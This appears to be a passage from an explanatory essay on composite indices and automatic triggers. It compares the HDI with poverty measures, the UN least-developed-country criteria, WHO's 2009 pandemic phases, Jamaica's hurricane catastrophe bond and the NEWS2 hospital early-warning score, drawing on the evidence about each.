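The Multidimensional Poverty Index picks up deprivation that the HDI misses. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) reports that 16.4 per cent of Indians are multidimensionally poor, although India is now in the HDI's high group. Worldwide, the HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, yet UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people live in multidimensional poverty, 51.5 million more than in the previous update. They make up 18.9 per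 cent of the population of the 108 countries covered, according to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026). The HDI and poverty figures are not strictly comparable, because the poverty figures come from household surveys conducted in different years. The 2025 technical notes still list a 2014 survey for China.

### One number or a dashboard?

Adding companion indices leaves the headline scale in place. Some economists would prefer to drop it and publish the separate measures side by side, as on a car's dashboard.

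The best-known case for this comes from a commission that the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008 under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In its 2009 report, the commission pointed out that a gauge combining a car's speed with its remaining fuel would not help a driver, who needs both readings because they call for different actions. The commission used the comparison to argue for measuring present well-being separately from whether it can last. It was less opposed to composites in general, and asked statistical offices to supply the data others would need to build them.

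Ravallion went further and called many composites "mashup indices", because their designers choose the ingredients and weights with little guidance from theory. He would rather measure each dimension with the best data available and let decision-makers weigh them, since their priorities differ. The government of a country with good schools and bad hospitals needs to know about the hospitals, which a total obscures.

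Alkire and Foster answered with a strong argument for the poverty index. Two hypothetical villages, each with four families, illustrate it. In the first, each family lacks a different thing: food, schooling, safe water or electricity. In the second, one family lacks all four and the others lack nothing. A dashboard that reports each deprivation separately would show the same result for both villages, with a quarter of families deprived on each measure. Only a measure that first adds up each family's deprivations can distinguish the villages.

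That advantage requires every indicator to come from the same survey, whereas Ravallion's dashboard could use a better or more recent source for each one. More importantly, the argument supports the poverty index but not the HDI. The HDI combines national averages, which don't show which people lack several things at once, so it adds no information to the four statistics it is calculated from.

The main remaining argument for the HDI is therefore Haq's argument about attention, which is a serious one. Zakaria Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, describes the index as one of the pioneering measures to complement GDP, and it has stayed in public debate for 36 years. Indian newspapers covered the 0.700 score within a day of its release, and they would be unlikely to have covered an extra 0.1 years of schooling.

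It is less clear whether the companion indices get a share of that attention. IANS's account of the Indian government's factsheet on the new figure includes gains in life expectancy, schooling and income and the country's low emissions per head, but not the 30 per cent loss to inequality. Open Magazine and Bhagatkar, a politician writing on his own website, both gave the loss prominence. Anyone could use the companion measures to qualify the headline figure, but nobody had to. This is a small sample of coverage from one country, and it can't show whether the extra measures have changed any policy.

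### When a development measure has consequences

India's move into the high group obliges nobody to act, but a country that leaves the UN's list of least developed countries loses benefits, usually after a transition period. Countries on the list can export many goods to rich markets free of tariffs, are exempt from some international patent rules and have access to dedicated aid funds. A false alarm, in which a country leaves the list too early, therefore takes away support it still needs.

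The Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts advising the UN, reviews the list every three years. It uses three criteria and doesn't merge them. The first is income per head. The second, the Human Assets Index, runs from 0 to 100 and averages six statistics on health and education, such as child mortality and adult literacy. The third, the Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index, averages eight, including how unstable a country's exports are and how many of its people live on low-lying coasts. The table gives the levels from the 2024 review, which apply until the next one in 2027.

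| Criterion | Level for joining the list | Level for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human Assets Index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country joins only if it meets all three criteria and agrees to join. It qualifies to leave if it reaches the leaving level on any two of the three at two consecutive reviews. The gap between the joining and leaving levels and the repeated review keep a country near the line from going back and forth. UNDP's 0.700 cutoff lacks this protection. A revision as large as the one to India's figures would be much less likely to change the outcome here.

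Under the two-of-three condition, a very high income cannot make up for narrowly missing both of the other criteria, but a country may fail one criterion by any margin. Tuvalu, a nation of low coral islands in the Pacific, meets the levels for income and human assets but is among the most vulnerable countries in the world. The committee recommended in 2012 that it leave the list. The UN's Economic and Social Council, which has to endorse such recommendations, has repeatedly put off a decision.

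A country can also qualify to leave the list on income alone, if its income per head is at least $3,918, three times the ordinary threshold. Equatorial Guinea left this way in 2017, when oil had made it rich on average but its human assets were still below the required level. Angola, another oil exporter, also qualified on income and was due to leave in 2021, but its income fell with the price of oil and the UN postponed its exit. At the 2021 review, the income-only threshold was twice the ordinary one, and the committee has since raised it to three times.

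Meeting the criteria does not remove a country from the list automatically. The committee makes a recommendation after reviewing the country's circumstances, the Economic and Social Council endorses it, and the General Assembly takes the final step. On 20 December 2004 the Assembly agreed that the Maldives should leave. Six days later the Indian Ocean tsunami struck the islands and destroyed property worth more than half of their annual national income. The Assembly delayed the exit, and the Maldives stayed on the list until 2011.

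## Scales tied to automatic action: pandemic phases and catastrophe bonds

After the tsunami struck the Maldives, the UN General Assembly could still postpone the country's exit from the list of least developed countries. Other triggers leave no room for review. A vaccine manufacturer that reserves a factory for pandemic orders wants to know exactly when its customers must buy, and an investor who insures a country against hurricanes wants to know exactly when the investment is lost. Both like a condition that an outsider determines and neither side of the contract can dispute. In 2009, such conditions committed governments to buying vaccine for what turned out to be a fairly mild pandemic. In 2024, Jamaica received no payout after a damaging hurricane because one such condition was not met.

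### Six phases for spread, none for severity

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used six phases to describe the threat from a new influenza virus. The table draws on *WHO Pandemic Phases*, from Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals, and *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas.

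| Phase | What the virus has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Circulated among animals, with no reported human infections |
| 2 | Circulated among animals and infected people |
| 3 | Caused scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community outbreaks |
| 4 | Spread between people well enough to sustain community outbreaks |
| 5 | Caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
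| 6 | Caused them in at least one country in another region as well |

WHO defined a pandemic as phase 6, and three countries could be enough to reach it. PAHO called clinical severity an important consideration, but neither the table nor the definition included it.

The omission made more sense before 2009. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee, explains that a decade of planning had centred on H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Planners could assume an H5N1 pandemic would be severe, so the main unknown was whether the virus would start to spread. The H1N1 virus of 2009 reached several countries within days, but the vast majority of patients did not need a hospital. Spread had served as a proxy for danger,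 much as wind speed once did for storm surge on the hurricane scale.

### What phase 6 set in motion

WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009. In *What is phase 6?* (2009), updated the same day, it judged the pandemic's overall severity to be moderate. Most people were recovering without medical care, and national levels of severe illness looked similar to those in an ordinary flu season. A day later WHO (2009) quoted its regional director Shin Young-soo as saying the new phase was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous".

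WHO had therefore published a supplementary indicator, in words, alongside the phase scale. But the obligations depended on the phase number. Some vaccine manufacturers had advance-purchase agreements with governments that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. WHO's guidance also listed national actions for each phase, and about three-quarters of countries had a pandemic plan by the time the virus appeared. Officials could adjust a plan when they read the word "moderate", but a purchase agreement that referred only to phase 6 did not allow for that adjustment.

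Critics soon accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich the manufacturers. The review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, found that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The committee had access to internal documents and found no evidence of commercial influence on the decision.

WHO was to blame for some of the suspicion. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO altered some of its online documents without notice or explanation, which looked like a quiet change of definition. It also kept secret the names of the experts who advised on the declaration. Five of them, and an adviser to the group, had declared potential conflicts of interest, which WHO published only when the pandemic was over. This secrecy might have passed unnoticed if the phase had been only a description, but the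 phase also triggered the release of money, so people had good reason to ask who was setting it.

### Would a severity measure have prevented the false alarm?

The committee's main criticism of the measurement itself was that WHO had no "consistent, measurable and understandable depiction of severity". It also called the phases needlessly complex, since there were more phases than distinct responses. The same objection applies to adding a Category 6 to the hurricane scale.

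It is doubtful that governments would have saved their money if the trigger had included severity. The committee concluded that severity remained very uncertain well past the time when countries had to order vaccine. In a study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico by 1 June, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those, about 24 people, died. Many of them were young. In August a council of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. Later estimates were about a fifth as high, which implies a central figure of roughly 12,000.

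A trigger that required proof of severity would therefore have fired too late in a severe pandemic. Acting early enough for a severe pandemic can mean producing unneeded vaccine in a milder one, as happened in 2009. This does not show that the tradeoff was worthwhile, and the committee did not examine the cost-effectiveness of the response.

Even "mild" was only a rough description of the 2009 flu pandemic. In the United States, 87 per cent of the dead were under 65. Children were seven times as likely to die as in a typical flu season, and working-age adults were twelve times as likely. A single severity score based on total deaths would have hidden this, because flu usually kills mostly old people and in 2009 it largely spared them.

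### Loosening the link between phase and action

The committee wanted to keep spread as the definition of a pandemic, reduce the phases to perhaps three, and measure severity separately. In 2013 WHO adopted four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and a transition back to normal. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the pandemic phase now meant a period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype, and no longer depended on a count of countries and regions.

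The larger change was that the phases went back to describing the situation instead of triggering action. WHO (2013) explained that a global phase is an "average" of the situation in all countries, so each government should act on its own circumstances. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* states that the phases are not linked to national actions.

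This protects a country from having to act on an outbreak that hasn't reached it. It also leaves more work to national health ministries, and many were poorly equipped for it. Of the 128 countries that answered a WHO questionnaire before the 2011 review, as few as 10 per cent had fully established the capacities that international rules required for detecting, assessing and responding to outbreaks. A ministry without good data may have to rely mostly on the global phase.

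### Two or three measures of severity

The United States already had a severity scale in 2009. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had introduced it in 2007, with five categories modelled on the hurricane categories and based on the share of patients who die. In 2013 Carrie Reed and colleagues at the CDC published a replacement with two dimensions. Transmissibility runs from 1 to 5 and is based on measures such as the share of people who fall ill in households, schools and workplaces. Clinical severity runs from 1 to 7 and is based on deaths and hospital admissions among the sick. Early in an outbreak, when the data are poor, officials only rate each dimension as lower or higher, and they assign the finer scores later.

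The 2007 categories left out how many people would catch the disease. Suppose one virus makes 30 per cent of the population ill and kills one patient in 1,000, while another makes 3 per cent ill and kills one in 100. Each kills 30 people per 100,000, but the first would rate much lower on a scale of deaths per patient. A scale of total deaths would rate the two equally, but it would not show that the first virus makes ten times as many people ill, including nurses and teachers. Officials need to know both the share of people who fall ill and the share of patients who die to see that the first virus calls for plans to cover absent staff and the second for more intensive care per patient.

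WHO's severity assessment, published in 2017, rates transmissibility and the seriousness of the disease, and adds a third dimension, the impact on health services and society. Each country sets its levels by comparison with its own past flu seasons. The impact rating depends as much on the place as on the virus, since one country's hospitals may absorb an outbreak that overwhelms another's. Health officials can use the method every winter, as the committee had recommended, to gain practice and a baseline before the next pandemic.

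There is little evidence on how well these changes work in a pandemic. A coronavirus caused COVID-19, so that pandemic did not directly test phases written for influenza.

The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report and respond to health threats, now have their own higher level of alarm. Amendments that countries adopted in 2024 and that took effect for most of them in September 2025 created the "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general may declare one for a communicable disease that is already an international public health emergency and meets four further conditions:

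1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and better-coordinated international action across governments and societies.

A disease has to meet all four criteria, so wide spread cannot make up for a mild illness that hospitals can handle. The new rule might still not prevent a repeat of 2009, because "high risk" leaves a good deal to judgement, and an expert looking at the Mexican figures in June 2009 could reasonably have thought hospitals were at high risk. The rule makes officials consider severity before they make a declaration, but it doesn't give them the data any sooner.

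### A bond that pays according to air pressure

Jamaica's hurricane bond has a stricter trigger than the pandemic phases because nobody has to declare anything. The World Bank sells a catastrophe bond to investors and agrees to insure Jamaica on the same terms. Jamaica pays a premium, and investors earn interest that includes compensation for the risk. If a storm meets the conditions, Jamaica receives some or all of the investors' money. If no storm does, they get it back when the bond matures.

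World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the mechanism, which was much the same in the $150 million bond of 2024:

1. A map divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for central pressure.
2. After a storm, an independent calculation agent plots its track and pressure from the US National Hurricane Center's data.
3. If the track crosses a box while the pressure is low enough for that box, the bond pays at least 30 per cent of its value. The share rises in a straight line to 100 per cent as pressure falls.

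Suppose payment for a box starts at 950 millibars and reaches the full amount at 910 (the 910 figure is invented). A storm that crosses the box at 930 millibars is halfway between, so it releases 65 per cent, or $97.5 million. A storm at 951 millibars releases nothing, and one at 950 releases $45 million. The sliding scale makes the exact reading matter less once payments start, but the payout still jumps sharply at the threshold.

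Central pressure has predicted hurricane damage in the United States better than peak wind has. The boxes also take account of where the storm goes, which a hurricane category does not. The trigger still does not measure rain, surge, or what the storm destroys.

### Beryl missed by about 15 kilometres

Hurricane Beryl passed Jamaica on 3 July 2024. *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis by the trade publication Artemis, put the storm's pressure at 959 millibars when it was closest. The track seemed to cross two of the bond's boxes, which required pressures of 950 and 940 millibars or lower. The nearest box it did not enter had a threshold of 960, so the storm would have qualified there by one millibar. In *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, Meenan calculates that Jamaica would have received at least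 $45 million if the track had been 15 kilometres further north or the pressure 10 millibars lower.

Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported that the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. The missing payout brought complaints that such bonds favour investors. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reported that hedge funds had earned about 20 per cent from catastrophe bonds the year before. Jamaica had more reason to object than in earlier years because donors had paid the premiums for its first bond, in 2021, while it was paying for the second itself, at a price around 60 per cent higher.

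Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the gap between what a trigger measures and what the policyholder loses. Because of this gap, a catastrophe bond can fail to pay after a destructive storm or pay out after one that did little harm.

Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of it. In the bond's risk model, the chance of a payout was 2.34 per cent a year, which is about one payout every 42 years. Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in Jamaica in 25 years relative to the size of the economy, so storms of its severity come about once every five years. The damage was therefore well short of what the bond was meant to cover. Meenan adds that Jamaica's finance ministry had never expected every storm to trigger every instrument, and that other sources could cover the government's costs.

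The comparison of frequencies is the best of these arguments, but it depends on which damage estimate is right. Jamaica's planning institute estimated damage and losses at 32.2 billion Jamaican dollars (about US$200 million), or 1.1 per cent of GDP, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024). *Hurricane Beryl*, the US National Hurricane Center's official report (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025), gives US$995 million, nearly five times as much, without a breakdown. If the higher figure is right, Beryl cost nearly 5 per cent of GDP, more than Hurricane Dean's 2.6 per cent in 2007, and was a much rarer event than Meenan supposes.

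Much of the harm also came from rain, which does not affect the bond's payout. Beryl's centre stayed 15 to 20 nautical miles offshore, but rainfall over Jamaica was generally 8 to 12 inches. Floods caused by the rain killed three of the four people who died there.

### Melissa and the case for a crude trigger

Hurricane Melissa came ashore in southwestern Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. The National Hurricane Center first estimated its central pressure at 892 millibars (*Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025) and later revised this to 897, according to The Weather Network's *305 km/h*.

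| | Beryl (2024) | Melissa (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Track | passed just south of the island | crossed the southwest coast |
| Central pressure (millibars) | 959 | 892, later revised to 897 |
| Damage and losses (planning institute) | about $200 million | $12.2 billion |
| Share of GDP | 1.1% | 56.7% |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Bond payout | none | $150 million |

The bond correctly paid in full for the storm that cost about 60 times as much as the other, but the two storms differed so much in strength that they were an easy test. A slow, wet storm with moderate pressure would be a harder test.

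The main argument for such a crude trigger is speed. World Bank (2025) announced the full payout on 7 November, ten days after landfall. On 19 November, World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion. The planning institute's full assessment, which added lost income and other costs, did not appear in the news until March, when Jamaica Observer (2026) reported a total of $12.2 billion. If the bond had insured actual losses, Jamaica might have waited months for a figure, and investors would have had good reason to contest it.

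After Beryl, two official bodies published loss figures that differ by a factor of five. Investors and the Jamaican government could have fought over those figures for years, but nobody seems to have disputed the pressure reading. Pressure readings can also be revised, however. Melissa's changed by 5 millibars, and a revision of that size could have decided a case as close as Beryl's. Artemis notes that the contract uses track data available soon after the storm, whereas some older bonds waited weeks for a reanalysis. Whoever drafts such a trigger therefore has to specify which version of the data to use, as well as the threshold.

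Even so, the payout covered little more than 1 per cent of the disaster's total cost. A trigger determines whether a payout is made and, in this case, how much of the insured sum is paid, but Jamaica had to decide beforehand how large a sum it could afford to insure.

### Other instruments for the storms a bond misses

Jamaica combines the bond with other funding in an approach called risk layering. It uses savings for small, frequent disasters, then loans arranged in advance, then a regional insurance pool, and finally the bond for the rarest and worst storms. Insurance costs more per dollar of cover than savings do, so it makes little sense to insure against disasters that happen every few years.

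After Beryl, the regional pool paid a total of $26.9 million, according to Meenan. CCRIF (2024), the Caribbean insurance facility that runs the pool, calculated $16.6 million from a model of government losses due to wind and surge. The difference presumably came from rainfall cover, which the facility assesses separately. Jamaica could also have borrowed $207 million from a credit line with the Inter-American Development Bank, though it does not appear to have done so. Meenan estimates the government's costs at between $85 million and $200 million, which the credit line could have covered. But Jamaica would have had to repay the loan, so the credit line gave it access to cash without transferring the loss to anyone else.

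Jamaica's layers of disaster funding work roughly like supplementary indicators to a headline scale, except that each layer also provides money. One instrument pays out based on a storm's pressure and position, and another based on modelled wind and surge losses. The government can spend its savings on whatever damage actually occurs, so it is left without funds only if every layer fails.

Jamaica could also ask for a bond that pays out more often. The replacement bond that the World Bank priced in May covers $200 million and has a 3.86 per cent chance of paying out each year, or about once in 26 years (World Bank, 2026). Some of the increase from the previous bond's probability may reflect a change of modelling firm rather than easier thresholds. The investors' margin is 6.75 per cent a year, or $13.5 million, while the expected payout is about $5 million a year. Jamaica would pay in advance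 for any false alarms that a more sensitive trigger added, and if prices stayed in the same proportion, it would pay more than twice their expected payout.

### Two kinds of error

Both readings were correct. The H1N1 virus had spread to several regions, and Beryl's pressure was above the thresholds of the boxes it crossed. People objected to the consequences. Phase 6 was a false alarm for a government that had bought vaccine against something like H5N1. Whether Beryl was a missed alarm depends on what Jamaica thought it was insuring and on which damage figure is right.

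In both cases the designers left out the quantity that mattered most, the deadliness of the virus or the financial losses from the hurricane, because it takes the longest to measure. Vaccine orders were due before anyone knew how deadly H1N1 was, and the cost of a hurricane is still unknown a week after landfall. Including these quantities would have made the triggers more accurate but too slow.

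Errors had different consequences in the two cases. Unused vaccine wastes money, but a country that orders too late in a severe pandemic loses lives, so it is reasonable to set the trigger for ordering vaccine low and accept some false alarms. Jamaica could survive a missed payout of $45 million because it had other funds. The same bond would be much worse value for a country with no credit line or regional pool.

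WHO responded to its false alarm by separating the phases from action, while Jamaica kept its automatic trigger and bought more cover. Bond issuers could not easily do the same as WHO, because investors would charge more or decline to invest if the payout depended on someone's opinion of how bad a storm had been. Vaccine buyers could adapt Jamaica's approach, though. A government might pay a small fee to reserve production when a virus starts to spread and commit to the full order only when severity data arrive, if it can tolerate the delay.

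Some of these problems can also be found before anyone signs a contract. Writing as an actuary in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, Xuan You recommends testing a proposed trigger against many plausible events and showing the buyer where the payout would not match the loss. For Jamaica, those events would include a strong hurricane that passes 30 kilometres offshore and floods the island with rain. For the pandemic phases, they would have included a virus that spreads around the world in weeks but sends few people to hospital.

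## Hospital early-warning scores: a total plus an alarm on any single sign

Hospitals can test a trigger on real patients instead of imagined events. Nurses measure ward patients' pulse, breathing and blood pressure several times a day, and hospitals can check the records a day later to see who became dangerously ill.

British hospitals used to use many different scores to decide from these measurements when to call a doctor. The same number could mean something else when a nurse changed hospitals, or sometimes only wards. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians, which sets standards for medical practice, introduced a common National Early Warning Score (NEWS). It published a revised version, NEWS2, in 2017, and the health service in England made this version compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019. The score adds up points for all the measurements, and any single extreme reading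 triggers a separate alarm.

### How nurses work out the score

The table gives the points in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use, and systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood-pressure figures.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
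| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Receiving extra oxygen | no | – | yes | – |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, or not fully awake |
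| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A normal reading scores zero, so it can't cancel out an abnormal one or dilute it as it would in an average. But no reading scores more than 3, so a single sign can never reach the main threshold of 5, however extreme it is. A patient who takes four breaths a minute gets the same 3 points as one who takes eight.

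The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what staff should do at each level.

| Score | Repeat measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | at least every 12 hours | routine monitoring |
| Total of 1–4 | at least every 4–6 hours | a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to get more help |
| 3 on any one measurement | at least hourly | the patient's medical team reviews the case and decides whether to get more help |
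| Total of 5–6 | at least hourly | a clinician or team trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
| Total of 7 or more | continuously | a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

Staff who are worried about a patient should call for help whatever the score. The two invented patients below have the same total.

| Measurement | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
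|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95%, no extra oxygen | 1 | 98%, no extra oxygen | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 124 | 0 | 86 | 3 |
| Pulse | 98 | 1 | 84 | 0 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | 36.8 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **3** |

A nurse assesses Patient A and will normally repeat the measurements in four to six hours. Patient B needs hourly measurements and an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, because low blood pressure can mean a serious infection, fluid loss or a failing heart. The low reading can also be a false alarm, since some healthy people naturally have low blood pressure.

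The committee that designed the score added the single-sign rule because its members thought nobody should ignore a reading extreme enough to score 3. But an alarm based only on single signs would miss a patient who scores 2 on everything except consciousness, for a total of 12.

### How well the total predicts serious illness

Before the launch, researchers tested the score on 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 acute medical admissions. It was better than 33 other scores at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within 24 hours. The College had also used this database to develop the score, which may have inflated the result.

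Later studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table draws on four of these studies. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) covered 100,362 admissions to a Birmingham hospital. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,586 emergency patients in Oslo. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* covered 898 patients in 26 Swedish hospitals, and *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* used records from California and Illinois.

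| Patients | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, all scores | death or intensive care within 24 hours | 0.85 |
| Birmingham, first score of each day | death or intensive care within 24 hours | 0.78 |
| Oslo | intensive care | 0.72 |
| Oslo | death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.69 |
| Sweden | death within 24 hours | 0.67 |
| Sweden | intensive care within 24 hours | 0.60 |
| California and Illinois, no suspected infection | death or intensive care | 0.65 and 0.62 |

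The American figures are for the original score and the rest for NEWS2. In Sweden both versions predicted cardiac arrest poorly.

The Swedish and Oslo results are lower partly because those patients were already very ill. Hospitals had sent a rapid response team to each of the Swedish patients, and the Oslo patients came from the two most urgent groups. It is much easier to tell a very ill patient from someone recovering well than to rank very ill patients against one another.

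### What the single-sign alarm adds

The Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012) set the same response for a score of 3 on any single sign as for a total of 5. Three years later Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, checked whether the two indicated equal danger. They used 942,887 sets of measurements from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. To stop patients with many measurements from dominating the result, they drew one set at random from each stay and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

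The table shows the odds of each event in the next 24 hours, relative to the odds for a patient with a total of 5.

| Score | Death | Cardiac arrest | Unplanned intensive care | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total of 4, including a single 3 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Total of 4, no single 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Total of 3, from a single 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
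| Total of 3, no single 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Patient B, with one very low blood pressure reading, belongs to a group with about a quarter of the risk of patients with a total of 5, yet the 2012 rule treated both alike. Among patients with the same total, those with a single 3 did slightly worse than those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule did not require a call to a doctor for patients with a total of 4 from milder signs, although they seemed to be at higher risk than Patient B's group. That difference was not statistically significant either.

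One sign, a temperature of 35.0 °C or below, carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5, though such readings were rare.

Jarvis and colleagues then calculated what each rule would have meant for the whole hospital.

| Rule | Calls to a doctor per day | Events detected per day | Share of events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
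| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

An event counts as detected if the rule would have triggered at least one call to a doctor in the 24 hours before it. Adding the single-sign alarm increased calls by 40 per cent and detected events by 3 per cent. With the total alone, doctors would answer about 74 calls for each event detected. The alarm would add 87 calls a day and detect one more event roughly every 11 days, or nearly 1,000 extra calls for each additional event. The gain was largest for cardiac arrests, where detection rose from 87.3 to 92.4 per cent.

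These figures may underrate the single-sign alarm. Staff in Portsmouth had to call for help only when the total reached 6, but they were encouraged to call whenever they were worried. If one alarming reading worried them more than several mild ones, some patients with a single 3 may have got help early and avoided a cardiac arrest. Several of the researchers had also helped design the score's predecessor, which was built around the total. Some of them or their wives held shares in the company whose software recorded the measurements.

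### Later evidence on single signs

Data from Birmingham support the Portsmouth result. Pankhurst and colleagues looked at the first score of each day. Of these 258,678 scores, 580 were followed within 24 hours by death or admission to intensive care.

| Rule | Alerts | Events caught |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 21,833 | 288 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 |

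The single-sign rule produced about 400 extra alerts for each extra event it caught. Lowering the threshold for the total from 5 to 4 would have produced about 250. A hospital that could handle more alerts would therefore have caught more events per extra alert by lowering the threshold than by adding the single-sign rule.

The share of events caught is much lower than in Portsmouth, mainly because one score a day gives a rule fewer chances to trigger an alert. Pankhurst and colleagues also left out patients with a do-not-resuscitate decision, who accounted for most of the deaths outside intensive care. When they counted every score instead of one a day, the single-sign rule increased alerts by 41 per cent, from 37.6 to 52.9 per 100 patients a day. The percentage increase in Portsmouth was almost the same.

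The single-sign rule looks better in frail older patients. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) followed 511 of them in three Belgian hospitals. Adding the rule raised the number of alerts from 523 to 879, and about one in ten of the extra alerts came before a real deterioration. But nine-tenths of the events counted as deterioration were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or fluids, which are far more common than deaths and cardiac arrests.

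Nurses seem to take a single extreme sign more seriously than the same total spread over several signs. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied evenings and weekends on respiratory wards in Nottingham. Among measurements with a total of 3, staff called for an urgent medical review in 2.8 per cent of cases with a single 3 and 0.4 per cent of the others. This makes the doubt about the Portsmouth figures more credible. Reviews were uncommon, but serious events are rarer. In Birmingham they followed only about 0.24 per cent of daily scores of exactly 3, so a few well-chosen reviews could hide a real risk.

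Jarvis and colleagues suggested keeping single-sign alarms only for readings more extreme than those that now score 3, perhaps set where the risk equals that of a total of 5. The Oslo hospital already used similar criteria, including more than 40 breaths a minute, where NEWS2 gives 3 points from 25, and an oxygen saturation below 85 per cent, where NEWS2 gives 3 points at 91 or less. These criteria predicted who would need critical care in the emergency department as well as a NEWS2 total of 5 or more did (AUC 0.69 for both), but they predicted deaths less well (0.57 against 0.62). The critical-care result may be too favourable, because the hospital used the same criteria to decide which patients got a resuscitation team.

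The number of abnormal readings may matter more than how extreme each one is. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015), the Portsmouth researchers simplified 36 scores so that every abnormal sign counted as 1. The simplified NEWS outperformed every other score except the full NEWS, but using it could have greatly increased the number of calls.

The Royal College of Physicians cited the Portsmouth study when it downgraded the single-sign alarm in 2017. Its *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) rates a score of 3 on any one sign as "low–medium" risk, a lower rating than for a total of 5 or 6. The practical change is smaller than the new rating suggests, because a single 3 still means hourly measurements and an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor. The same revision also assigned 3 points to new confusion, so new confusion alone can set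 off the alarm.

### The cost of too many alarms

Staff who answer many unnecessary alarms can become slower to respond or start to ignore them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Adding an alarm can therefore make the existing ones less effective, and a count of calls does not capture this effect.

In Nottingham, only 6.5 per cent of scores of 5 or more led to an urgent medical review. This doesn't prove alert fatigue, because experienced nurses there filter the alerts and many patients already had a treatment plan. The nurses also used their judgement to pick up patients the total missed, since 15 per cent of reviews were for patients who scored below 5. Reviews at a score of exactly 5 were the least likely to change treatment (38 per cent, compared with 58 per cent overall). Gonem and colleagues suspect that staff often requested these reviews because the protocol required them.

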